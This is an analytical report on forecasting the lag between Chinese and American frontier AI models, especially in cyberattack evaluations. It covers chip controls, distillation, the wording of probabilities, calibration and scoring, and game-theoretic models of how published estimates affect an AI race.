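GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps in June and K3 averaged 17 in July, but this trend is a poor basis for a projection because the two models come from different companies and the steps are not equally hard. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. By July, the strongest released American models were finishing the attack in six or seven attempts out of ten. People can cite K3's ten runs to argue either that China has matched Mythos Preview or that it is far behind.

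### Developers' forecasts about each other

In the same conversation in May, Amodei guessed that other AI labs were one to three months behind Anthropic. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the model finished AISI's simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts and passed 71.4 percent of expert-level cyber tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview. Both models date from April, so on these tests OpenAI was less than a month behind. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics have pointed to similar results on other cyber benchmarks. Amodei did not name a test, and he may have meant general ability or models that nobody outside the companies has seen. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) had repeated a report that OpenAI was about six months behind,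 which is much further from these test results than Amodei's guess.

Amodei guessed that Chinese models would take six to twelve months to catch up. Counting from April 2026, that means between October 2026 and April 2027. If one complete run is enough, K3 caught up almost three months before the start of that range. Under the stricter thresholds, we don't yet know whether the guess was right.

Alex Stamos, who works at the security company Corridor and does not build frontier models, made a narrower forecast in April. He told Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that open-weight models would catch up in finding bugs in "something like six months", which meant October. In June, security researchers said that a new model from Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) could already match the latest American models at finding bugs, though it trailed them in other tasks.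 If so, Stamos was right that the gap would close, but his date was about four months too late. This evidence is second-hand, from OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race*, a short summary of another outlet's report. A month later, K3 failed to achieve full code execution, which also shows that a model can be good at finding flaws and still be poor at exploiting them.

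Other statements are too loose or too early to score. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" (quoted by the blogger Simon Willison), a prediction too vague for any date to prove wrong. Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, put American models "at least several months ahead". It argued that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stopped Chinese companies from getting round chip controls and distilling American models. This forecast has a number and a year, but it depends on policies that governments may adopt only in part. Anthropic would also benefit from those policies, since they would hold back its competitors.

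On at least one test, each forecast whose date has passed was too slow. These forecasts are few and all concern one family of models, so it would be rash to shorten every forecast because of them. Developers can also be too optimistic about their own schedules. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and was behind schedule by the end of the month.

### Chips and the time between releases

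Z.ai's delay is part of the evidence that the lag may now be growing. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, describes a US rule that took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in data centres abroad, which let them use the chips without importing them. The rule requires licences for such rentals above the equivalent of roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

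Moonshot is especially vulnerable to losing overseas access because it rents computing power for training and prefers overseas providers. It usually leaves six months between major releases: K2 came out in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. According to one of the sources, Moonshot expects the interval to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all overseas access, which could delay K4 until about the middle of 2027.

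A longer interval between releases raises the average lag even if each new model is as competitive as the last, because the lag keeps growing until the next release. Suppose Moonshot were the only Chinese developer near the frontier and each of its models started five months behind. With six months between releases, the lag would rise from five months to eleven and average eight. With twelve months, it would rise to seventeen and average eleven, three months more. In practice, other Chinese companies release models in between, which would shorten the lag, but a developer short of chips might start each cycle further behind.

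The evidence for the direction of this adjustment is fairly good, but its size is mostly a matter of judgment. Moonshot's estimate assumes a complete loss of overseas computing, which the US government hasn't imposed. Companies already providing these services have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, and officials will review requests case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that the effect would vary by developer. Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. He called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

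Anthropic doubts that Chinese hardware can fill the gap soon. Its policy paper cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Developers can also try to build models that need less computing power. Z.ai claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, perform as well as models with two to three trillion. Anthropic replies that finding such improvements takes a lot of computing power, because researchers have to run many experiments. Both companies benefit if people believe them, and the next few Chinese flagship models will be better evidence than either company's claims.

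### Distillation, theft and published research

Restrictions on distillation should affect the lag sooner than restrictions on chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that developers use other models' outputs mainly in post-training, which refines a model for particular tasks and supports the smaller releases between flagships. Limits on computing power have more effect on pretraining, the large first stage that builds a model's basic abilities. A forecaster might therefore allow for a delay to minor updates within months of restrictions on distillation, and for a later delay to the next flagship from restrictions on chips.

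In September 2026, the FBI and two other US agencies joined Anthropic in accusing Chinese developers of distillation. Beijing rejected the accusations, and Moonshot says K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture. Reports of what happened when access became harder are more useful for a forecast. One source in The Business Times said better safeguards had helped delay GLM-5.5. Another said Moonshot had also slowed down and had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models. If both accounts are right, the safeguards work, but a developer can get around some of them by using another company's models. Both accounts are anonymous, and neither shows how many months the safeguards add.

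The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly on cyberattack benchmarks. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for offensive cyber work, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of it. The lag would then be longest in the skills that the leader guards best. GLM-5.2's results don't fit this explanation. Anthropic also accuses Z.ai, the model's developer, of distillation, yet CAISI's results put GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall and only about four in cyber. Moonshot may simply have trained K3 less on cyberattack tasks.

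Theft could shorten the lag far more abruptly. A state that stole a model's weights would have the capability the same day, so this risk is better represented by adding a small, separate probability of a lag close to zero than by moving the whole forecast forward a month or two. Just Security reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. The size of this probability is still a judgment, because access to a model is much less than a copy of its weights, and one incident is not enough to estimate a rate.

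Forecasters also have to judge the effect of published research. Past lags already reflect whatever help Chinese developers got from American papers, so a forecaster should adjust for research only if the leader starts to publish noticeably more or less.

### Where the figure of nine months comes from

In late November, Ahmed (2026) argued in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. Ahmed started from Mozilla's estimate of a three-to-six-month lag and added the news about chips and distillation. Reuters had reported the delays at Z.ai and Moonshot only the day before.

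The nine months appear to be Ahmed's own extrapolation rather than a measurement. The figure is plausible. Ahmed may have assumed that doubling the interval between releases adds three months to the average lag, then added that to the top of Mozilla's range. A nine-month lag would also not be new, since it falls well within Epoch's range of 4 to 14 months. Ahmed would have to name an index and a date for the claim to be scored, because "up to nine months" would also be true if the lag stayed at four.

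### Models a rival hides or chooses not to build

Moonshot deliberately limited the hacking ability of K3.1 Pro, which poses a different problem for forecasters. The company says it removed cyber-related data from the model's training. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's internal cyber test, and a similar version without the restrictions scored 90.5 percent. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro did better than K3 even with the restrictions.

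If the comparison is genuine, Moonshot has built a model that is better at cyber attack than the one it released. A forecaster therefore has to say whether "arrival" means that a rival has a capability or that anyone can download a model with it. Defenders worried about criminals care mostly about when such a model can be downloaded, while a government worried about a foreign intelligence service cares about when the rival has the capability.

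The chance that a rival releases a matching model by a given date is the chance that it can build one by then, multiplied by the chance that it would release it. If those are 70 percent and 60 percent, the forecast is 42 percent. Chip supply and past lags help estimate the first number, while the second depends on what the developer and its government want. Moonshot has said it aims not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", but it could still release models that match what American models can already do. China has also proposed export controls on AI technology that generates malware, which might discourage other Chinese companies from publishing such models.

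Unreleased models are even harder to account for. Anthropic says that Chinese developers seem to be moving away from open weights and keeping their best models proprietary. Outsiders can still test a proprietary model if the company sells access to it, but not if the company keeps it internal. In the US, Anthropic's August 2026 report mentions an internal model "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

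Hidden models on both sides partly cancel out when measuring a lag, but not when forecasting the date a rival will have a capability. Once the forecaster has fixed the leader's starting date, only the rival's hidden models can shift the rival's date, and they can only make it earlier than forecast. A public test can show that a rival has reached a threshold, but a poor result doesn't rule it out, because the rival may have a stronger model it hasn't released.

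## How to state probability, confidence and date

In March 1951, the US intelligence agencies completed an estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. They wrote that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had agreed the wording, what odds the board meant. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls telling him about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

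Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20 percent to about 80 percent, although they had all approved the same sentence. This shook Kent even more than the chairman's misreading. The members hadn't noticed that they disagreed, so they had no reason to argue over which figure the evidence supported. The agencies repeated the phrase when they reviewed the estimate that May.

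Kent and his colleague Max Foster drew up a table that matched five phrases to odds, from "almost certain" (about 93 percent) to "almost certainly not" (about 7 percent). They had first tried eleven phrases but dropped them because intelligence evidence was too inexact for such fine distinctions. They reserved "possible" for things that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody can estimate, and ruled out modifying it with adjectives such as "serious".

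That rule helps with questions such as whether a Chinese company is hiding a much stronger model. An estimator with no evidence either way can write "it is possible" and stop there. But Kent warned that readers stop paying attention if an estimate contains many unimportant possibilities.

### The scale in Directive 203

Kent never got the agencies to adopt his table, but they now have an official one in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence signed in January 2015. The directive, *Analytic Standards* (ODNI, 2015), requires analysts who express a likelihood in words to use one of two sets of terms.

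| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

An analyst who mixes the two sets of terms has to add a note saying that the paired terms mean the same thing. Otherwise a reader might think that "probable" in one paragraph and "likely" in the next express different odds.

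The scale helps only readers who know the writer is using it. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three others, in which "likely" means 66 to 90 percent for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66 to 100 percent for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and 60 to 90 percent for NATO. An event with a 57 percent chance is therefore "likely" in an American intelligence report but not in a NATO one. CAISI, a testing agency, put 95 percent error bars on its scores for GLM-5.2 but wrote only that the model was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release.

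### Likelihood and confidence

Probability is how likely an event is, and confidence is how good the evidence behind that estimate is. A fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, and we can say so with high confidence. A forecaster who knows nothing about a rival's secret models might also give a 50 percent chance that one of those models can pass a certain test. Ten more coin tosses shouldn't change the first estimate, but one leaked test result could move the second to 90 percent. A reader deciding whether to act now or wait for more evidence therefore needs to know the confidence as well as the probability.

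Under the directive, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that the rival will probably catch up by June" combines the two, and a reader may take "high confidence" to mean that the rival is very likely to catch up. Analysts can avoid this by writing two sentences: "The rival will probably catch up by June. We have high confidence in this judgment because we have tested its latest model." ODNI also asks analysts to explain what makes them uncertain and, where appropriate, to name developments that would change the judgment.

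The rule has not ended disagreement about what confidence levels should measure. A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, which the government released in 2024, reports that all agencies gave most weight to the quality of sources, but some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Most reports seemed to default to "moderate". An estimate should therefore give the reason for its confidence level, since agencies use the same level to mean different things.

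Probability and confidence are also connected. The university's paper gives "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow. We have low confidence in this judgment" as an example of nonsense. Weak evidence can't justify a probability above 95 percent, which rules out nearly every alternative. An estimator with poor evidence should usually move the probability closer to how often similar events have happened.

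Some official reports state confidence but not probability. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes one example, the US intelligence agencies' 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. The assessment included a guide to probability terms, but its key judgments used none of them. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that President Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers could not tell how likely any of the agencies thought this was.

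In 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency tried a clearer system in two of its main report series, according to the CIA. Analysts gave the probability of each judgment as a percentage. According to the National Intelligence University, they used letters to show their confidence in the sources, so that readers wouldn't confuse the two. The agency dropped the experiment, although some of its later reports still gave odds in numbers.

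### How readers interpret probability words

The largest study of how the public reads these words tested the fixed scale of terms that the IPCC, the United Nations climate body, uses in its reports. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues asked laypeople in 24 countries what probabilities they thought the IPCC's statements conveyed, using 25 samples and 17 languages. About 10,000 people took part, according to *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a FERN news report on the study. Only 27 percent understood the terms as the IPCC intended. The share rose to 40 percent when the researchers gave the numbers alongside the terms.

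EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reviews studies showing that people read terms for high probabilities as lower than intended and terms for low probabilities as higher. A warning that a rival will "very likely" pass an AI capability threshold would therefore sound too weak, and saying that this is "very unlikely" would sound too alarming. EFSA also found that giving readers a table converting the terms to numbers helped only slightly.

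Readers' own opinions affect what they take from a vague statement, which is how one of the climate researchers explained the misreadings, according to FERN. Intelligence research offers similar evidence. Researchers asked people to read intelligence reports and estimate the probabilities that the reports implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* points out that those estimates correlated strongly with the readers' personal forecasts. If the same happens with AI, readers who already believe that China is about to catch up and readers who doubt it will both find support in a sentence such as "China may soon match the leading models".

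Interpretations of probability terms also vary by language and culture. Chinese readers interpret the IPCC's terms less consistently than British readers do, and their interpretations are further from the official definitions. People in both countries will read an American estimate of Chinese AI, so a misunderstanding could affect how each government judges the other.

Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to let its authors narrow the range next to a term when the evidence allowed, as in "Likely (65%–75%)". This format suits estimates about AI because the word helps readers who are uncomfortable with numbers, and the number defines the word. But in the climate study most people misread the terms even when the numbers were supplied, so the number should be in the sentence itself, not in an appendix.

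Most participants in these studies were not officials, who might read more carefully. But the specialists on Kent's board differed by 60 percentage points in how they read a sentence they had approved themselves. In 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30 percent chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were favourable.

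### Scoring a forecast of 70 percent

A numerical forecast can also be scored. The most common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

B = (f − o)²

Here f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 1. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores.

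Suppose two research groups forecast whether a rival will release a model that passes a certain test by 30 June. One gives a 70 percent chance and the other 50 percent.

| Forecast | Score if the rival passes | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| 50% | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 |

The 70 percent forecast's Brier score is 0.16 better than the 50 percent forecast's if the rival passes and 0.24 worse if it doesn't. It does better on average only if the true probability is above 60 percent. A group that moves from 50 to 70 percent merely to sound decisive will usually worsen its average score.

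If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The forecaster can't change the first part, which reflects how unpredictable the event is. The second part is smallest when f equals p. Forecasters therefore get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and both exaggeration and excessive caution make it worse.

### How much precision is worth keeping?

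Many analysts think numbers make a judgment look more rigorous than it is. In 2007, the National Intelligence Council said it avoided precise figures because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". If this objection were right, rounding forecasts into broad categories would do no harm and might even help by removing false detail.

Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 380 questions covered topics such as elections, economic growth and nuclear tests. The researchers calculated Brier scores for the original percentages, then rounded each forecast to the middle of a broader category and scored it again. They looked separately at "superforecasters", the top 2 percent of performers each year.

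| Rounded to | Average loss of accuracy, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven terms of Directive 203 | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Three confidence levels | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two categories, as with "we assess" | 31.4% | 562.0% |

Phrases such as "we assess" or "we judge" imply only that a statement is more likely true than false, so they divide all probabilities into two categories.

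The superforecasters' losses look very large partly because their original scores were so good. Suppose one of them gives a 2 percent chance to an event that doesn't happen and scores 0.0004. With three equal categories, the forecast becomes 16.7 percent and the score rises to 0.028, about seventy times as high. A few such cases raise the average loss a great deal. Their median loss was 55 percent with three categories and 1.7 percent with the seven official terms.

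These results weigh against using confidence levels or "we assess" in place of probabilities. They weigh much less against Directive 203's seven terms, which reduced most forecasters' accuracy by less than 1 percent. The stronger reason to publish a number is that readers misunderstand the terms. An estimator doesn't need to worry about whether a probability is 71 or 72 percent. When the volunteers could choose any percentage, about three-quarters of their forecasts were multiples of five.

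The volunteers gave all their forecasts as numbers, which the researchers later rounded into categories. The study therefore measures the information lost by rounding. It does not show whether people think differently when they have to choose a word.

### Why calibration needs a series

If the rival fails the test, the group that forecast 70 percent gets the worse score. It may still have made the better forecast, because events with a 70 percent chance fail to happen three times in ten. Similarly, the fact that nobody invaded Yugoslavia in 1951 doesn't show that Kent's 65 percent estimate was too high.

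Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. To measure it, someone has to collect many forecasts of, for example, about 70 percent and check whether about 70 percent of them came true. Twenty forecasts are too few to distinguish a good forecaster from an overconfident one. If the events really had a 70 percent chance, 10 to 18 of them would usually happen, and if they had only a 50 percent chance, the usual range would be 6 to 14. With 100 forecasts, the ranges are roughly 61 to 79 and 40 to 60, so the two cases are easy to tell apart.

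A publisher that made five forecasts every quarter would have 100 after five years, though only some would be near 70 percent. The forecasts would provide even less evidence if many of them depended on the same factor. For instance, one change in American chip controls could delay every Chinese developer and make a dozen forecasts wrong at once. Forecasts about different companies, skills and periods would provide more independent evidence.

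Each question in the series needs a threshold and test conditions fixed in advance, a deadline, and someone to decide the result. The publisher has to count every forecast, including the embarrassing ones. If it later changes a forecast, it needs to keep the old figure in a revision log.

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian intelligence analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts covered the Middle East and Africa for the unit that writes strategic assessments for the Canadian government. They gave each forecast a probability on a nine-point scale in internal drafts, and the unit removed the numbers before sending the reports to readers. Two outside experts later judged whether the events had happened.

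The forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases, and the average Brier score was 0.074. Someone who gave every event the same probability, equal to the share of all the events that happened, would have scored 0.240. That person would have been perfectly calibrated but useless, because the forecasts wouldn't have separated the events that happened from those that didn't. Mandel and Barnes measure this ability to separate them as discrimination. The Brier score combines it with calibration:

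0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The 0.240 measures how unpredictable the events were, the 0.182 is the improvement from discrimination, and the 0.016 is the penalty for imperfect calibration.

That penalty came mostly from underconfidence, which was greater on harder and more important questions. The best simple correction changed a stated 75 percent to 90 percent. A publisher of AI estimates shouldn't copy this correction, because its forecasters may be overconfident. Mandel and Barnes give other intelligence agencies the same warning. The Canadian unit could find its bias only because its drafts included numbers.

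The study also shows how often vague wording prevents scoring. About 16 percent of the forecasts had no number because analysts had used words such as "could" or "might". Of those with a number, about 20 percent had no clear outcome, usually because nobody had defined the event precisely. To check whether leaving out either group had made the analysts look better than they were, the researchers added each group back separately. The average score was 0.090 with the unclear outcomes and 0.097 with the forecasts that had no number, which they counted as 50 percent. Both scores are still good. In a larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) could code only 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts. This subset was also well calibrated and underconfident.

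### Rare and distant events

These studies support forecasts about the next few months better than forecasts about 2030. The tournament forecasts came an average of 76 days before the questions closed, and Friedman and colleagues say their data can't show what precision is worth over several years. The Canadian forecasts covered about a year at most. A forecast that a Chinese model will match a particular American one within nine months falls within that range, but the agencies' statement that China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030 would fall outside it even if they added odds.

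Good forecasting results in Canadian intelligence are weak evidence that anyone can forecast a technical breakthrough. Analysts who forecast elections or wars can draw on many earlier cases, and in most months governments and borders stay as they are. AI forecasters have only a handful of cases in which a rival caught up, and the models change every few weeks.

Forecasts of rare events are hard to score even with a long record. If a forecaster gives a 2 percent chance to each of 50 independent events, such as the theft of a particular developer's model weights within a year, and is right, there is about a 36 percent chance that none of them happens. If the true risk of each is 4 percent, that chance is still about 13 percent. Fifty forecasts with no events would therefore do little to show whether the forecaster had underestimated the risk by half.

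The findings about wording are easier to apply to long-range estimates. "Serious possibility" is as ambiguous in an estimate for 2035 as in one for next month, and a clear threshold is no harder to set for a distant date. An estimator can also forecast earlier steps toward a distant event, such as whether Chinese chips will have trained a leading model by a certain date. Repeated errors in those forecasts would be a good reason to doubt the long-range one, though accurate forecasts would not prove it right.

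When nobody could make a sensible estimate, Kent's colleagues called their document "intelligence assumptions for planning" and explained where the evidence ended. They once worried that readers might separate a table of figures from its warnings, so they printed a warning across the table in red. Charts of AI progress often circulate without their reports, so a publisher can likewise put the main limitation and the cut-off date inside the image.

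### The dates an estimate needs

An estimate of a rival's AI needs at least five dates.

| Date | What it means |
|---|---|
| Information cut-off | The last day on which evidence could enter the estimate |
| Test date | When the testers ran the model |
| Publication date | When readers could first see the estimate |
| Forecast window | The first and last days on which the event would count |
| Review or expiry date | When the publisher will reconsider the estimate or withdraw it |

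A report's information cut-off and publication date can be far apart. The National Intelligence University paper on confidence levels had a cut-off of 30 April 2019, but the public could not read it for another five years. A cover date can also mislead. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July 2026 but gives the developer's market value as of 17 July. This is harmless because market value has no bearing on the model's ability, but if a new Chinese model had come out between those dates, readers would not have known whether CAISI had taken it into account.

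The test date matters because companies update their models and testers change their settings. A result from January may not describe the model that customers use in March, even if the name hasn't changed. When testing takes several weeks, the publisher should give the start and end dates.

Leading models also keep improving after the cut-off. At scaling01's doubling time of about four months, the length of software task they can complete grows by a factor of 2^(m/4) in m months, or about 2.8 in six months. If the best model could complete a ten-hour task when the estimators stopped collecting evidence, the best model six months later could complete one of about 28 hours.

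| Age of estimate | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 2.8 times |

A lag stated in months stays accurate longer than a statement of what the rival can do. Suppose the rival was eight months behind at the cut-off and could complete a 2.5-hour task. If it keeps pace for six months, it will still be eight months behind but able to complete a task of about seven hours. A reader who compares the rival's old task length of 2.5 hours with the leader's new one of 28 hours will see an elevenfold gap and wrongly conclude that the rival is 14 months behind.

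Arrival forecasts also go out of date, because each month without a match lowers the chance of one by the forecast date. Suppose a publisher gives a 70 percent chance that the rival will pass a test within six months, spread evenly over the period. Three months without a pass rule out half of that 70 percent. The chance of a pass in the remaining three months is then 0.35 / 0.65, or about 54 percent. The 70 percent figure is outdated by that point, although the original forecast may have been sound.

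Reviewing the estimate every three months seems reasonable at the present pace, or sooner if the rival releases a major model or a government changes its chip rules. The review should happen even if the estimate stays the same, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the publisher has confirmed it or forgotten it. ODNI requires analysts to say whether a major judgment is new, unchanged or different from earlier published analysis.

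### A model estimate

It helps to have several people check an estimate against these requirements before publication. In an experiment described in *Better Together*, 15 trained raters assessed 64 analytical reports using criteria based on Directive 203. Individual raters were unreliable, but their combined ratings were good, and the paper recommends using at least three people.

The country, the test and all the results in the following estimate are invented.

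> This example is invented. A developer in Country B will probably (70 percent) release a model between 15 January and 30 June 2027 that completes the 32-step Harbour test in at least three of ten attempts. We have moderate confidence in this judgment, because we tested Country B's best released model but cannot see its unreleased ones. On 5 January, that model completed one attempt in ten, with 100 million tokens per attempt. An independent laboratory will repeat the test under the same conditions within 30 days of each new release. The January result raised our forecast from 55 percent in October, and tighter chip controls would lower it. We published this estimate on 15 January 2027, using information available up to 8 January. We will next review it on 15 April 2027, and it expires on 30 June 2027.

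## How published estimates change a race

Even a clear, well-calibrated forecast can affect the outcome it predicts, because the leader and the rival both read it and may change their plans. A leader that learns its rival is close might skip safety tests to stay ahead, or decide that an agreement is worth more than a lead it is about to lose. Mathematical models help show which conditions would produce each reaction.

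### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

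If a team wins without a disaster, it gets a payoff of 1 and the other teams get 1 − e, where e measures how much a team minds losing, which the paper calls enmity. A disaster gives every team 0. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader is ahead by Δ in capability. If the leader's safety level is s and the trailing team lets it win, the trailing team's expected payoff is (1 − e)s. To win instead, the trailing team has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. Cutting safety therefore pays when

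s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader stays ahead as long as its safety is no higher than Δ/e. Less safety would only make a disaster more likely, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least e.

With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of a disaster is 70 percent. With e = 0.5, its safety is 0.6 and the chance is 40 percent. Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule, which we can check for the second case. The trailing team could win with safety just under 0.3, but it can also expect 0.3 by losing (half of the leader's 0.6), so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader raised its safety to 0.8, the trailing team could get almost 0.5 by winning but only 0.4 by losing.

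A published estimate can change what the leader believes about its lead, Δ. Suppose that e = 1, the true lead is 0.3 and the rival knows it, but an estimate convinces the leader that its lead is only 0.1. The leader cuts its safety level to 0.1, and the chance of a disaster rises from 70 to 90 percent although the rival is no closer than before. If the estimate instead convinces the leader that its lead is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the rival can overtake it with a safety level just under 0.2. The leader then loses the race, and the chance of a disaster is about 80 percent. Both errors increase the danger in this example, but exaggerating the rival's progress increases it more.

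### Why more information can raise the average risk

Armstrong and colleagues also ask how dangerous the race is on average when teams know different amounts. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and µ. A large µ means that ability matters much more than risk-taking in deciding who wins. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of a disaster:

| Setting | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
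|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 4, e = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

According to the paper's abstract, danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. The last two rows fit that conclusion, but the first doesn't. Public information can be safer when µ and e are both low, as stated in a later section of the paper. With e = 0.5, publishing everyone's capabilities makes the race safer until µ reaches about 1.7.

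When teams know only their own capabilities, a strong team is careful because it expects to win anyway. Only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if the other team is weak too. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety whenever the other team is close behind, even if both are strong. As µ grows, it becomes rare for both teams to be weak, but closely matched teams remain fairly common. Doubling µ from 2 to 4 therefore cuts the risk to a quarter when teams know only their own capabilities, but only to a little over half when capabilities are public.

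A race is safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, because each then thinks it has an equal chance of winning and so has something to lose by being careless. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to this position, since nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. No publisher can restore that ignorance today, because developers can measure their own models. If a publisher stays silent about a rival, developers still know their own capabilities but not the rival's.

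The results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, the team with the best score always wins and cutting safety always saves time, even though a serious accident could force a developer to stop work. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster would hurt every team equally. If it mainly hurt the team that caused it, a trailing team would have less reason to take risks to overtake. In the public case, teams also know each other's capabilities exactly, whereas estimates of China's lag can differ by months.

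Increasing the number of teams from two to five also raises the risk under public information, from 67 to 83 percent when µ = 1 and e = 1. This matters for AI because several companies in each country compete with one another as well as with foreign rivals. The model leaves out agreements between teams, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

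### When the stronger team can still lose

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the best score always wins. In their model of two states, each state's performance k is still its capability minus its safety, but performance only improves its chances:

probability of winning = σ(m × (own k − rival's k))

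Here σ is the function that CAISI uses to turn ability into a probability of success. The number m measures how decisive the race is, or how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. A lead of 0.3 gives a 57 percent chance of winning at m = 1, 86 percent at m = 6 and almost 100 percent at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's.

Making both states' capabilities public increases the risk when m and enmity are both high, compared with a race in which each state knows only its own capability. It reduces the risk when m is lower. With µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, the effect reverses at m = 6. As m approaches zero, neither state takes any risk, whether or not capabilities are public, because cutting safety would hardly improve its chances. Two states that know they are evenly matched have a strong reason to cut safety in a decisive race, but they quickly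 become more careful as luck matters more. States that don't know each other's capabilities adjust more slowly, and the weak ones keep taking risks.

The harm from disclosure can be very small even in a perfectly decisive race. For µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, Armstrong's formulas give a disaster risk of about 49 percent whether capabilities are public or private. The difference is large only when ability matters much more, as in the last row of the table above.

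Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical cases. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it was slightly behind. President Eisenhower had given the speed of the American satellite programme a low priority, but he now raised that priority, and the country launched its first satellite four months after Sputnik. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race. Argentina and Brazil could have built nuclear weapons, but they knew how far ahead the nuclear powers were and stayed out of the race.

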